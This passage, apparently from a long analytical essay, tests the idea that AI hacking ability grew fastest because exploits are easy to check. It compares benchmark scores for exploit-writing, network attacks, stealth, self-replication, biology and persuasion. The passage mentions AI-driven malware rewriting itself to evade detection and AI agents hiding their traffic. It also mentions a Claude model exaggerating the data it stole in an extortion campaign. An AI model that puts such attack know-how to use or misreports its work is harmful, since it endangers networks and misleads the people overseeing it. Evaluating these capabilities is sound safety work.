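The reverse experiment would train a model on ordinary programming alone and then test its hacking. OpenAI's Codex models, built for programming, come fairly close to this. OpenAI saw sharp jumps in performance on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. All three came before the first model it trained directly to identify vulnerabilities.

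Programming practice may not explain all three jumps. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also the first model that OpenAI trained to condense its earlier work and carry on, which helps with long tasks in any field. OpenAI later published scores that cast doubt on the third jump:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
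| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 with further training for programming. It solved no more puzzles than GPT-5.2, so the third jump seems to have come with the general model. But the extra training hardly raised programming scores, so comparing the two models is a weak test of whether better programming leads to better hacking.

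GPT-5.3-Codex had the direct security training, and its puzzle score rose by ten points. But it also gained 13 points on command-line tasks and 26 on using a desktop computer, neither of which tests finding vulnerabilities, so better general skill at operating a computer could explain the puzzle gain. The puzzle scores in the table follow the command-line scores closely and the software engineering scores hardly at all, though three related models are too few to establish a pattern.

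OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), by contrast, reports no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles. The two documents probably measure different things. The system card counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model's chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt rises from 30% to 50%, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts only rises from 98.6% to almost 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore have become more reliable on puzzles that its predecessor could already solve occasionally.

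The other results in the system card don't suggest that the security training helped either. Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws should have benefited most from it, but the average success rate was 72%, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, the average success rate rose from 68% to 86%. Irregular used different scaffolds for the two models, so small differences in scores may not reflect a difference in ability. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, the number of scenarios solved rose from 8 to 12 out of 15. One of the new successes required the model to find a modified program on the network, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the necessary memory addresses.

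Security training may have contributed to that success. But overall, GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on long tasks with many steps, as one would expect from a better general agent.

### The jump to Mythos Preview

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the week of the announcement, disputes that general training could produce Mythos Preview's ability. It argues that a sudden leap in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, and suggests that Anthropic trained the model directly on hacking. Hacking would suit such training almost perfectly, because there is plenty of software to practise on and success is much easier to judge than to achieve. Anthropic also already had environments for programming tasks and for testing its models' hacking, and could have turned them into training tasks. The author calls this highly speculative and claims no inside information.

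Even on this account, programming mattered because it let the model succeed at some hacking tasks, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes.

The argument depends on hacking having improved more than other skills. Percentages are a poor measure for comparing gains, because a score of 80% has little room to rise. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are somewhat better. The first two tests in the table come from Bennett's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, and the third comes from Cheng and colleagues.

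| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| USAMO 2026 (competition mathematics) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 times |
| ExploitGym, using the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | 12 times |

By this measure, exploit-writing improved more than software engineering but less than mathematics. The comparison is crude because the growth in odds depends on each test's mix of easy and hard problems, and the USAMO has only six problems. Still, the improvement clearly wasn't confined to hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

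Some of the hacking results look much more abrupt. Carlini and colleagues report that in an experiment on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But an exploit, like an attack on a simulated network, requires many steps in a row to succeed, so a moderate improvement in general reliability can look like a new ability. If each ExploitGym task took 20 equally hard, independent steps, raising the success rate per step from about 82% to 92% would turn 15 successes into 157.

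Another of Anthropic's tests fits this explanation. Carlini and colleagues had models search for crashes from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, and graded the worst crash from each on a scale of one to five. In the lowest two grades, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. In the top grade, which means complete control over what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. Small gains at each step would produce modest growth in the low grades and a sudden appearance of top-grade crashes, but so would training aimed at building exploits.

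Model size is another possible cause. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. But in *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi writes that Mythos Preview was also above the trend on Anthropic's index of general ability, which he finds unsurprising because the model is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits but only modestly above Mythos Preview. A large effect of size could explain this, though Anthropic may also train the two lines differently.

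Programming and hacking have generally improved together, and the time horizons that METR and AISI measured for them doubled at nearly the same rate. This correlation doesn't show what caused the gains, because a larger model, better reasoning or more training in both skills would raise both scores. The correlation also seems to weaken on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3, for example, did well enough on easier hacking tasks but could not complete any exploits on ExploitBench.

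### The range of possible answers

General training probably explains most of the improvement in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's models improved sharply before the company says it directly trained any of them to identify vulnerabilities, and in the small experiments with security training, the resulting models at best rivalled larger general ones. Security tasks may still have contributed, since "directly trained" does not rule out training on puzzles and code review.

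The evidence for 2026 is consistent with almost any split between general training and training on hacking. If Anthropic's statement is true in its broad sense, general improvement could explain nearly all of the jump to Mythos Preview. If the blog post is right, general training produced the first successes and hacking tasks produced most of the rest. Security training is unlikely to have contributed nothing across the industry, because OpenAI and Xiaomi both say they used it and Brumley's partners were receiving thousands of tasks a month. It is just as unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because a model that always fails at hacking learns nothing from practising it.

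Karpathy did not count on skills carrying over to tasks that the AI had not practised, so the more general training contributed to hacking ability, the worse the result fits his view. If practice on ordinary code produced a model that can take control of a browser, a great deal carried over. Hacking would then be poor evidence that AI first masters the particular tasks a computer can check, even though exploits are among the easiest things to check.

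## Did the easily checked fields and stages advance faster?

AI's hacking ability grew quickly, but the verifiability forecast holds only if that ability also grew faster than AI's ability in fields where work is harder to check, and if AI learned to write exploits before it learned to avoid detection or deceive people.

### Hacking beside software and mathematics

Software engineering is the field closest to hacking, and programs can check work in the two fields about equally well. On AISI's reading of METR's results, the software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 (every 4 if Claude Mythos Preview is included), compared with every 4.7 months for hacking. Over two years, these rates would multiply the software horizon by about 52 and the hacking horizon by about 34, but the hacking estimate is too uncertain to show that software advanced faster. Estimates of individual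 models' horizons are even less certain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

AI's progress on software tasks also sped up at about the same time as its progress on hacking. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, its time horizon on software tasks had doubled only every 196 days, according to METR (2026). Wei and Karpathy's argument implies that AI would advance at similar speeds in two well-checked fields, but a general improvement in AI would have the same effect. The two trends also overlap slightly, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes some cybersecurity tasks.

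METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to published results from other fields. In competitive programming, contest mathematics and science exam questions, models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, which doubled every two to six months. On tests of using websites and desktop programs, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so models were about two years behind on these tasks. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its time between failures about every 20 months.

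The computer-use results show that checkability doesn't determine which field is ahead. A program can check whether a model saved the right file or filled in the right form, yet models were far worse at these tasks than at mathematics. The paper on one of the tests attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Self-driving fits the forecast better. It is hard to practise by Karpathy's criteria, because a crash cannot be undone and every kilometre takes real time to drive. But this is weak support, because Tesla's software is a different kind of AI from a language model and METR had to measure its progress by a different method.

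METR's researchers also point out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them through reinforcement learning. Their study covers hardly any of the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It therefore mostly compares well-checked fields with each other, but testing the forecast requires comparing them with poorly checked ones.

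### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AISI has tested both biology and hacking, so at least the same organization produced both sets of results. The table converts the scores in its Frontier AI Trends Report to odds. AISI published the biology scores relative to the average for experts with PhDs, which was 38%. Models scored about 40% below that average in 2022 and up to 60% above it in 2025, which implies scores of roughly 23% and 61%.

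| AISI's test | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking | 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) | 10 times |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | 5% (late 2023) | 40% (mid-2025) | 13 times |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% (early 2023) | 60% (summer 2025) | 29 times |
| Open-ended biology questions | 23% (2022) | 61% (2025) | 5 times |

Several of these scores are bounds, such as "less than 9%", so the growth figures are rough. Biology scores grew least, even though they cover the longest period. AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers, which is noisier than checking for a recovered flag, so the slower growth fits the forecast.

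The dates when models reached expert level suggest the opposite order. AISI first saw a model beat the biology experts in early 2024, but no model completed an expert-level hacking task until 2025. Neither measure is clearly the right one. Answering a question is easier than carrying out an attack, and a model can learn many of the answers from the text used in the first phase of training.

Progress within biology doesn't closely match how easily tasks can be checked, either. Models began to write feasible instructions for laboratory experiments in late 2024. Language models scored these instructions on a ten-point scale, and AISI confirmed only some of them in a laboratory. But in 2025, models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. One problem was that they joined the pieces in the wrong order. A program could compare the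 finished design, which is a text file, with a correct one, so if the forecast were right, we would expect faster progress on this task. The length of the task may have mattered more than the quality of the check.

Laboratory work has objective results, but they take a long time to obtain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks, attempting tasks that modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff measured the results with instruments, without knowing which group each sample came from.

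Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. On growing cells, one of the individual tasks, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from a moderate loss to a 2.6-fold gain.

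The laboratory trial measured what novices achieved with AI's help, not what AI can do by itself, so comparing its small effect with AI's strong answers to biology questions is not a fair test of the forecast. The fair comparison is with RAND's hacking trial, which used models from the same year and also found mostly insignificant differences in completion. AI raised novices' completion of the easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points and their success at growing cells by about 14. The results are similar even though work in one field takes much longer to check than in the other. However, the hacking trial kept the models' safeguards on, while the laboratory trial switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, so the hacking figure may understate what AI could add.

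### Why persuasion is a hard case

An attempt at persuasion succeeds if somebody changes their mind. Checking each attempt takes a person's time, and people respond differently, so the check is slow, expensive and noisy by Wei's criteria. If training required five million checked attempts, as in DeepSeek-AI's run, 14-minute conversations would take more than a million hours of people's time. If AI masters checkable tasks first, it should be much further behind experts at persuasion than at hacking.

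Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was already more persuasive than elite debaters. In four experiments at Oxford and AISI, people held text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while AI moved it by 12.9.

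When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI beat the debaters in about November 2025, several months before Mythos Preview turned 18 browser flaws into full exploits. If we measure AI against the best humans, it succeeded first at debate, which is poorly checked.

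One reply from defenders of the forecast is that developers can turn a slow human check into a fast automatic one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. Those predictions can then guide another model. But in the 2026 experiments, the researchers used ordinary commercial models without special training and instructed them to provide information. Those models may still have learned to be convincing from the older form of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer.

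Another reply is that AI's lead seems to come from producing large amounts of relevant text quickly, which it learns to do in any field. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation also closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Even so, a tie with coached champions is a strong result for a skill that the forecast expects to lag.

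Experts also outperform novices by less in persuasion than in hacking. Members of the public with no preparation moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters moved them by less than twice as much. An expert hacker can do things that a novice cannot do at all. Beating experts at persuasion may therefore take less skill than matching them at hacking, which weakens the comparison more than the other replies do.

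The result also depends on when the researchers measured persuasion. They contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders was 1.5 points. An opinion rating taken straight after a chat is a poor measure of lasting persuasion, which takes much longer to check.

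The experiments compare AI with people in a single period, so they don't show how fast AI's persuasiveness grew. AISI found that larger models were more persuasive and that training aimed at persuasion helped more than size, but neither result gives a yearly rate. There is also no way to convert percentage points of opinion change into hours of expert hacking. The persuasion results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can reach expert level only where a computer can check the work, but weaker evidence about whether checkable skills grow faster.

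### Exploits, movement and stealth

On simulated networks, where a program can check the result, models learned to move between machines at about the same time as they learned to write exploits. In real attacks, the speed of movement has varied. In the PaperCut campaign, an attacker took control of one network's main administrator account within minutes. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* cites a Kaspersky finding that attackers using an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI against schools and universities needed two minutes to establish themselves but three to four days to take over the network. The slower takeover looks like the delay that Heelan expected on live networks, but two incidents are too few to show a pattern.

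The best measured evidence on stealth is Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, although it was far better at attacking AISI's Zero Energy network. The forecast predicts this difference. But the evidence comes from one company's tests of two models, and the company did not design the tests to compare stages.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports Google's observation that AI attack tools are fast but noisy, which supports the same conclusion, although Google expects them to become stealthier as the models improve. But Google can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence would miss a well-hidden AI intruder.

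Some attackers do use AI to avoid detection. In 2025 Google found malware that used a language model to rewrite its own code while running so that it would be harder to detect, a technique Google considered "still nascent". By May 2026 attackers were also using AI to write decoy code, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents changed their internet addresses automatically and worked from a victim's own cloud systems, so their traffic looked legitimate. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and collected thousands of login credentials. None of these reports gives the share of attempts that went undetected.

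The evidence on gaining access is just as uneven. AISI's ranges start after the attacker is already in, so they don't test this stage. Attackers have used AI to write deceptive emails to chosen targets, but reports of this don't include success rates. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI could be good at deceiving people. But they used paid volunteers in long chats, who are easier to reach than an employee who may delete a suspicious email after one line, and a short email has no room for dozens of factual claims.

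### Failed tests and missing tests

Poor test results at a stage support the forecast if the check for that stage is weak, but a lack of testing does not, because there would be no results whether models were good or bad at it. Irregular's evasion tests and Claude's exaggerated claims about the data it stole for GTG-1002 show actual weaknesses. Performance against human defenders is mostly untested. AISI wrote in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but Zero Energy still had no human defenders.

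A model may be weak at a task for reasons other than how hard the task is to check. In AISI's self-replication tests in 2025, models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. Testers can check all of these steps on a simulated system, so the later ones were probably just harder.

The gaps in the published results also tend to fall in the poorly checked stages, because testers struggle to score those stages too. The results would therefore seem to favour the forecast even if models were improving equally fast at every stage.

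| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking grows about as fast as other well-checked fields | Horizons doubled every 4.7 months in hacking and 4.2 in software | Computer use grew at a similar rate but from a far lower level | Fairly good for growth rates, though the tasks overlap |
| Hacking grows faster than poorly checked fields | Slower growth in biology scores and self-driving | AI passed experts in biology earlier and beat elite debaters | Weak, because the units and periods differ |
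| Exploit-writing comes before staying hidden | Little gain in Irregular's evasion tests, and noisy attack tools | Attackers already use AI for disguise, with unknown success | Limited, with one direct comparison of two models |
| Exploit-writing comes before deceiving people | No direct evidence | AI persuaded people better than experts did | Weak, because persuasion in a paid study is not fraud |
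| Exploit-writing comes before judging the value of data | Claude presented public information as a discovery | Claude chose which data to steal in an extortion campaign | Anecdotes from one company |
| Private practice comes before success on defended networks | Irregular found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets | Some real break-ins were very fast | Poor, because AISI's ranges had no human defenders |

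Testers could fill the largest gap with existing kinds of checks. They could ask a security team to watch a simulated company for several weeks, with an AI intruder on some days, a human intruder on others and none on the rest. The team would report every suspected intrusion, and the testers would record how often and how soon the team was right. Each trial would take days, so nobody could train a model on millions of them, but testers could repeat the exercise with successive models to see whether stealth is improving more slowly than exploit-writing.

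## Rival explanations for the speed of the gains

AI's hacking ability grew quickly, as Wei and Karpathy's argument implies, but several other explanations imply fast growth too. An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. Suppose fast growth had a 90% chance of happening if verifiability drives progress, and an 80% chance if AI is simply improving at everything. (Both numbers are invented.) Then

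new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) = old odds × 1.125.

Someone who started at 50% should move to about 53%. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 20 independent observations like this, and repeated tests of the same few models are far from independent. A single observation that is 60% likely under one explanation and 20% likely under the other would triple the odds. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the explanations predict clearly different results.

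### Knowledge of code and of old mistakes

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) argues that a model has most of the information it needs before anyone gives it a task. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, writes that models have absorbed vast amounts of source code, along with every documented type of flaw and the known ways to exploit it. In his view, finding a new flaw therefore mostly means recognising a known pattern and working out whether an attacker's input can reach the flawed code.

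Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini told Ptacek about a very simple procedure that relies on Claude's knowledge. Carlini had Claude search for flaws once from each source file in a project, then verify its own reports in separate runs. Claude found a serious flaw in Ghost, a website publishing system, that exposed the site's database. A sanitizer would not normally report such a flaw, so Claude may have used its knowledge both to find the flaw and to check it. Ptacek puts the procedure's success rate at "almost 100%", but he doesn't say who judged the successes. Only 11% of the reports Anthropic later sent to curl described vulnerabilities.

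Knowledge is only part of Ptacek's explanation. He also mentions that exploits are easy to test and that an AI agent never gets bored. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a post about the essay, Willison (2026) summarises the explanation as "baked-in knowledge, pattern matching ability and brute force".

One of Ptacek's colleagues expects AI to find flaws in everything, but only variations on well-documented ones. Experts have never written down many of their techniques, and he thinks it is not yet clear whether models can rediscover them. If knowledge is the main cause of the gains, models should struggle with those techniques even when a program can check the result perfectly, whereas they should eventually learn them through training if the main cause is verifiability.

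Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, gave five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, programs from five public security exercises. They then replaced the variable and function names with meaningless labels, leaving the flaws unchanged. Some models could exploit two of the original programs, but none could exploit any of the renamed ones. The models may have remembered published solutions. But meaningful names also help a reader understand code, so the renaming may have removed useful clues. The models tested are also much less capable than those of 2026.

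Knowledge of security flaws does not easily explain the timing of the gains. The older types of flaw were well documented long before 2024, and earlier models had presumably been trained on that documentation too, so something else must have made later models better at using it.

### What the laboratories chose to train

In November 2025, Karpathy called verifiability the best predictor of what AI would automate. He added a second condition at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia on 20 April 2026 (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). In an edited transcript (Karpathy, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026), he attributes AI's uneven abilities to both whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. Companies build more training environments for work that pays well, such as programming. He thinks they have left out many other checkable tasks because those are less economically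 useful.

Karpathy's example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. He says the improvement came from someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the training text, though some people attribute it to general progress. A program could check a chess game equally well before and after that decision, so checkability can't explain why the improvement came when it did.

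Karpathy also posted a summary of the talk written by a language model. It gives a "rough formula" that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Taken literally, this means that even perfect verifiability doesn't help if the laboratories ignore the task. Karpathy's own remarks are less strict, since he says outsiders can still train a model on a checkable task the laboratories have neglected.

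The addition makes his account more plausible but harder to refute. If AI improves slowly at a checkable task, a defender can say AI companies didn't care about it. A fair test would need a separate measure of attention, such as the number of training environments a company bought for each task, recorded before anyone saw the results. Companies keep these figures secret. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, so the relevant attention may have gone to programming in general.

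The attention and verifiability explanations differ on whether models should improve quickly at valuable work that is hard to check. Companies that pay for working code presumably also want it to be simple and well organised, but a test suite only shows whether it works. Karpathy finds that models write bloated, repetitive code, and that they couldn't simplify one of his small programs however often he asked. He suspects that training has no reward for good style, or a poor one. Working code and tidy code have the same customers and programming languages, so the models' weakness at tidiness favours verifiability over attention, though the evidence is only one programmer's impression.

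### General ability and digital work

Better hacking may be part of a general improvement in AI. A larger model that reasons better should be better at hacking, mathematics and giving advice, whether or not a program can check the results. This explanation fits the similar growth in hacking and software engineering as well as verifiability does, and it is a better fit for AI's victory over elite debaters, because persuasion is hard to check.

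The unevenness of AI's abilities counts against the explanation that hacking improved quickly because general ability did. Karpathy points out that a model able to find zero-days may tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. But such mistakes don't show how fast each ability grew, and general ability could have risen quickly everywhere and still left some gaps. Only a comparison of growth in well-checked and poorly checked skills could settle the matter, and that comparison is missing.

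Another explanation is that hacking is entirely digital, so a model can attack a copy of a program a thousand times while a biologist waits for one dish of cells to grow. This explanation overlaps with verifiability, since Wei's argument also relies on quick iteration.

The explanations lead to different predictions about digital work that is hard to check. If a task only has to be digital for AI to improve at it quickly, AI should improve as quickly at judging ambiguous security alerts as at writing exploits. The persuasion results give this view some support, but models' weakness at operating websites and desktop programs counts against it.

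### Cheap failures and neglected software

An attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an imagined attacker could exploit this to improve an open model without outside help, by methods such as making more attempts, revising the instructions and training the model on its own successes. (The lead author is Boyi Wei, not the Jason Wei who proposed verifier's law.) With eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, the attacker could raise the model's performance on hacking puzzles for high-school students by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

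The researchers allow only one attempt on targets that the attacker can't reset, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords.

AISI's time horizons grew quickly even though they require 80% success on a fixed token budget. If tolerance for failure explained the gains, models should have become much more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, but not much more reliable on each attempt.

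Failures are also tolerable only if the attacker can recognise a success. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that a reliable check lets attackers know when they have succeeded, and that the expected profit pays for all the attempts. Tolerance for failure and financial reward therefore make a good check more valuable, so they complement verifiability as an explanation at least as much as they compete with it.

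The supply of easy targets is a better explanation for the number of flaws AI has found in real software. Ptacek says a shortage of expert attention has protected much of the world's software. Experts were willing to study the obscure workings of fonts because font code could help them break into browsers, which are valuable targets. Few would spend weeks on a printer or a hospital's database. A model no better than a competent human could find many flaws there because nobody had looked.

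This can't explain progress on benchmarks such as ExploitBench, where every model faces the same list of flaws. It also doesn't fit FFmpeg well, since AI found old flaws there after years of fuzzing and human review. But it makes totals from real software a poor measure of progress, and the error can go in either direction. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. One model finds 30 of them, and the developers fix those. A better model then finds 40% of the remaining 70, which is 28, so the number of discoveries falls even though the second model finds a larger share of the flaws.

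Attackers in 2016 could also fail many times with little consequence, since they needed only one success, and they had plenty of old, neglected software to target. Fuzzers exploited both advantages on an enormous scale without gaining general hacking ability. These advantages can make better models more productive, but they don't explain why the models improved after 2024.

### Tests exist where checking is easy

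The choice of what to measure could also make checkable skills appear to improve faster than others, even if they don't. Jason Wei acknowledges that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. In a small example of this selection, Jin and colleagues left two security exercises out of their study "due to challenges in automated verification". One concerned programs that run with special privileges, and the other concerned writing the code that an exploit runs once it succeeds. The study therefore has no results for how well models do on these exercises.

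Such omissions can distort the overall picture. Imagine 100 skills, half of them easy to check, and suppose AI improves quickly at half of each group. Testers build benchmarks for 40 of the checkable skills and only 10 of the others:

| | Benchmarks | Fast progress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Hard to check | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Four out of five visible successes are then on checkable skills, even though checkability makes no difference in this example. Comparing the share of successes within each group, instead of the totals, removes the error as long as the skills in the benchmarks are typical of their groups.

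The hard-to-check skills that get tested may not be typical of hard-to-check skills in general. Testers tend to choose ones they can still score somehow, for example by asking a debater's audience to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, and these are probably more checkable than the ones nobody tests. If AI does master checkable tasks first, comparing the share of tested skills it has mastered in each group would therefore understate the gap between the groups. So selection can exaggerate the evidence for the forecast when people count successes, and hide some of it when they compare success rates.

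Selection can also speed up real progress. A popular benchmark gives companies a score to compete on, which may lead them to train for the skill it measures. The skill then improves faster partly because it was easy to measure.

### Same problems, same check, unfamiliar languages

The best way to separate the explanations is to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) comes close to doing this with ordinary programming. It tested five models on 80 problems in several programming languages. A program accepted a solution only if it passed all six test cases, so the check was equally good in every language.

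The best models solved all 80 problems in the popular languages Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of five languages designed to be strange. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like a play. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, listed about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

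A good way to check answers was clearly not enough for the models to do well, but the experiment can't show which obstacle mattered most. The models had seen little code in these languages, companies had no commercial reason to train on them, and the languages are awkward by design. Giving the models three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models better ways to use the check by letting them edit files and run programs while they worked on four of the languages. GPT-5.4, which had previously scored at most 11.2% in any language, solved 99.7% on average, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

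The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate code in the strange languages instead of writing it directly, then ran and corrected those programs. When the researchers prohibited this, scores fell by up to 63 percentage points (Vaughan 2026). The models therefore needed both their knowledge of Python and the chance to test their work. Kimi K2.5's low score shows that the tools didn't help much without enough skill to use them.

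These results count against any explanation based on a single cause. They also weaken the view that a company must train a model on a particular task before the model can do it, because GPT-5.4 succeeded in languages that OpenAI had little reason to care about. General programming skill and a way to check the result were apparently enough.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on hacking. They could plant equivalent flaws in programs written in a familiar language and in a newly invented one, then have the same models attack both, with and without the ability to run the code. If the unfamiliar language reduced the models' success more than being unable to run the code did, knowledge would matter more than checking when a model is in use, and the opposite result would mean checking matters more. Repeating the experiment with successive models would show whether newer models depend less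 on knowledge or less on checking.
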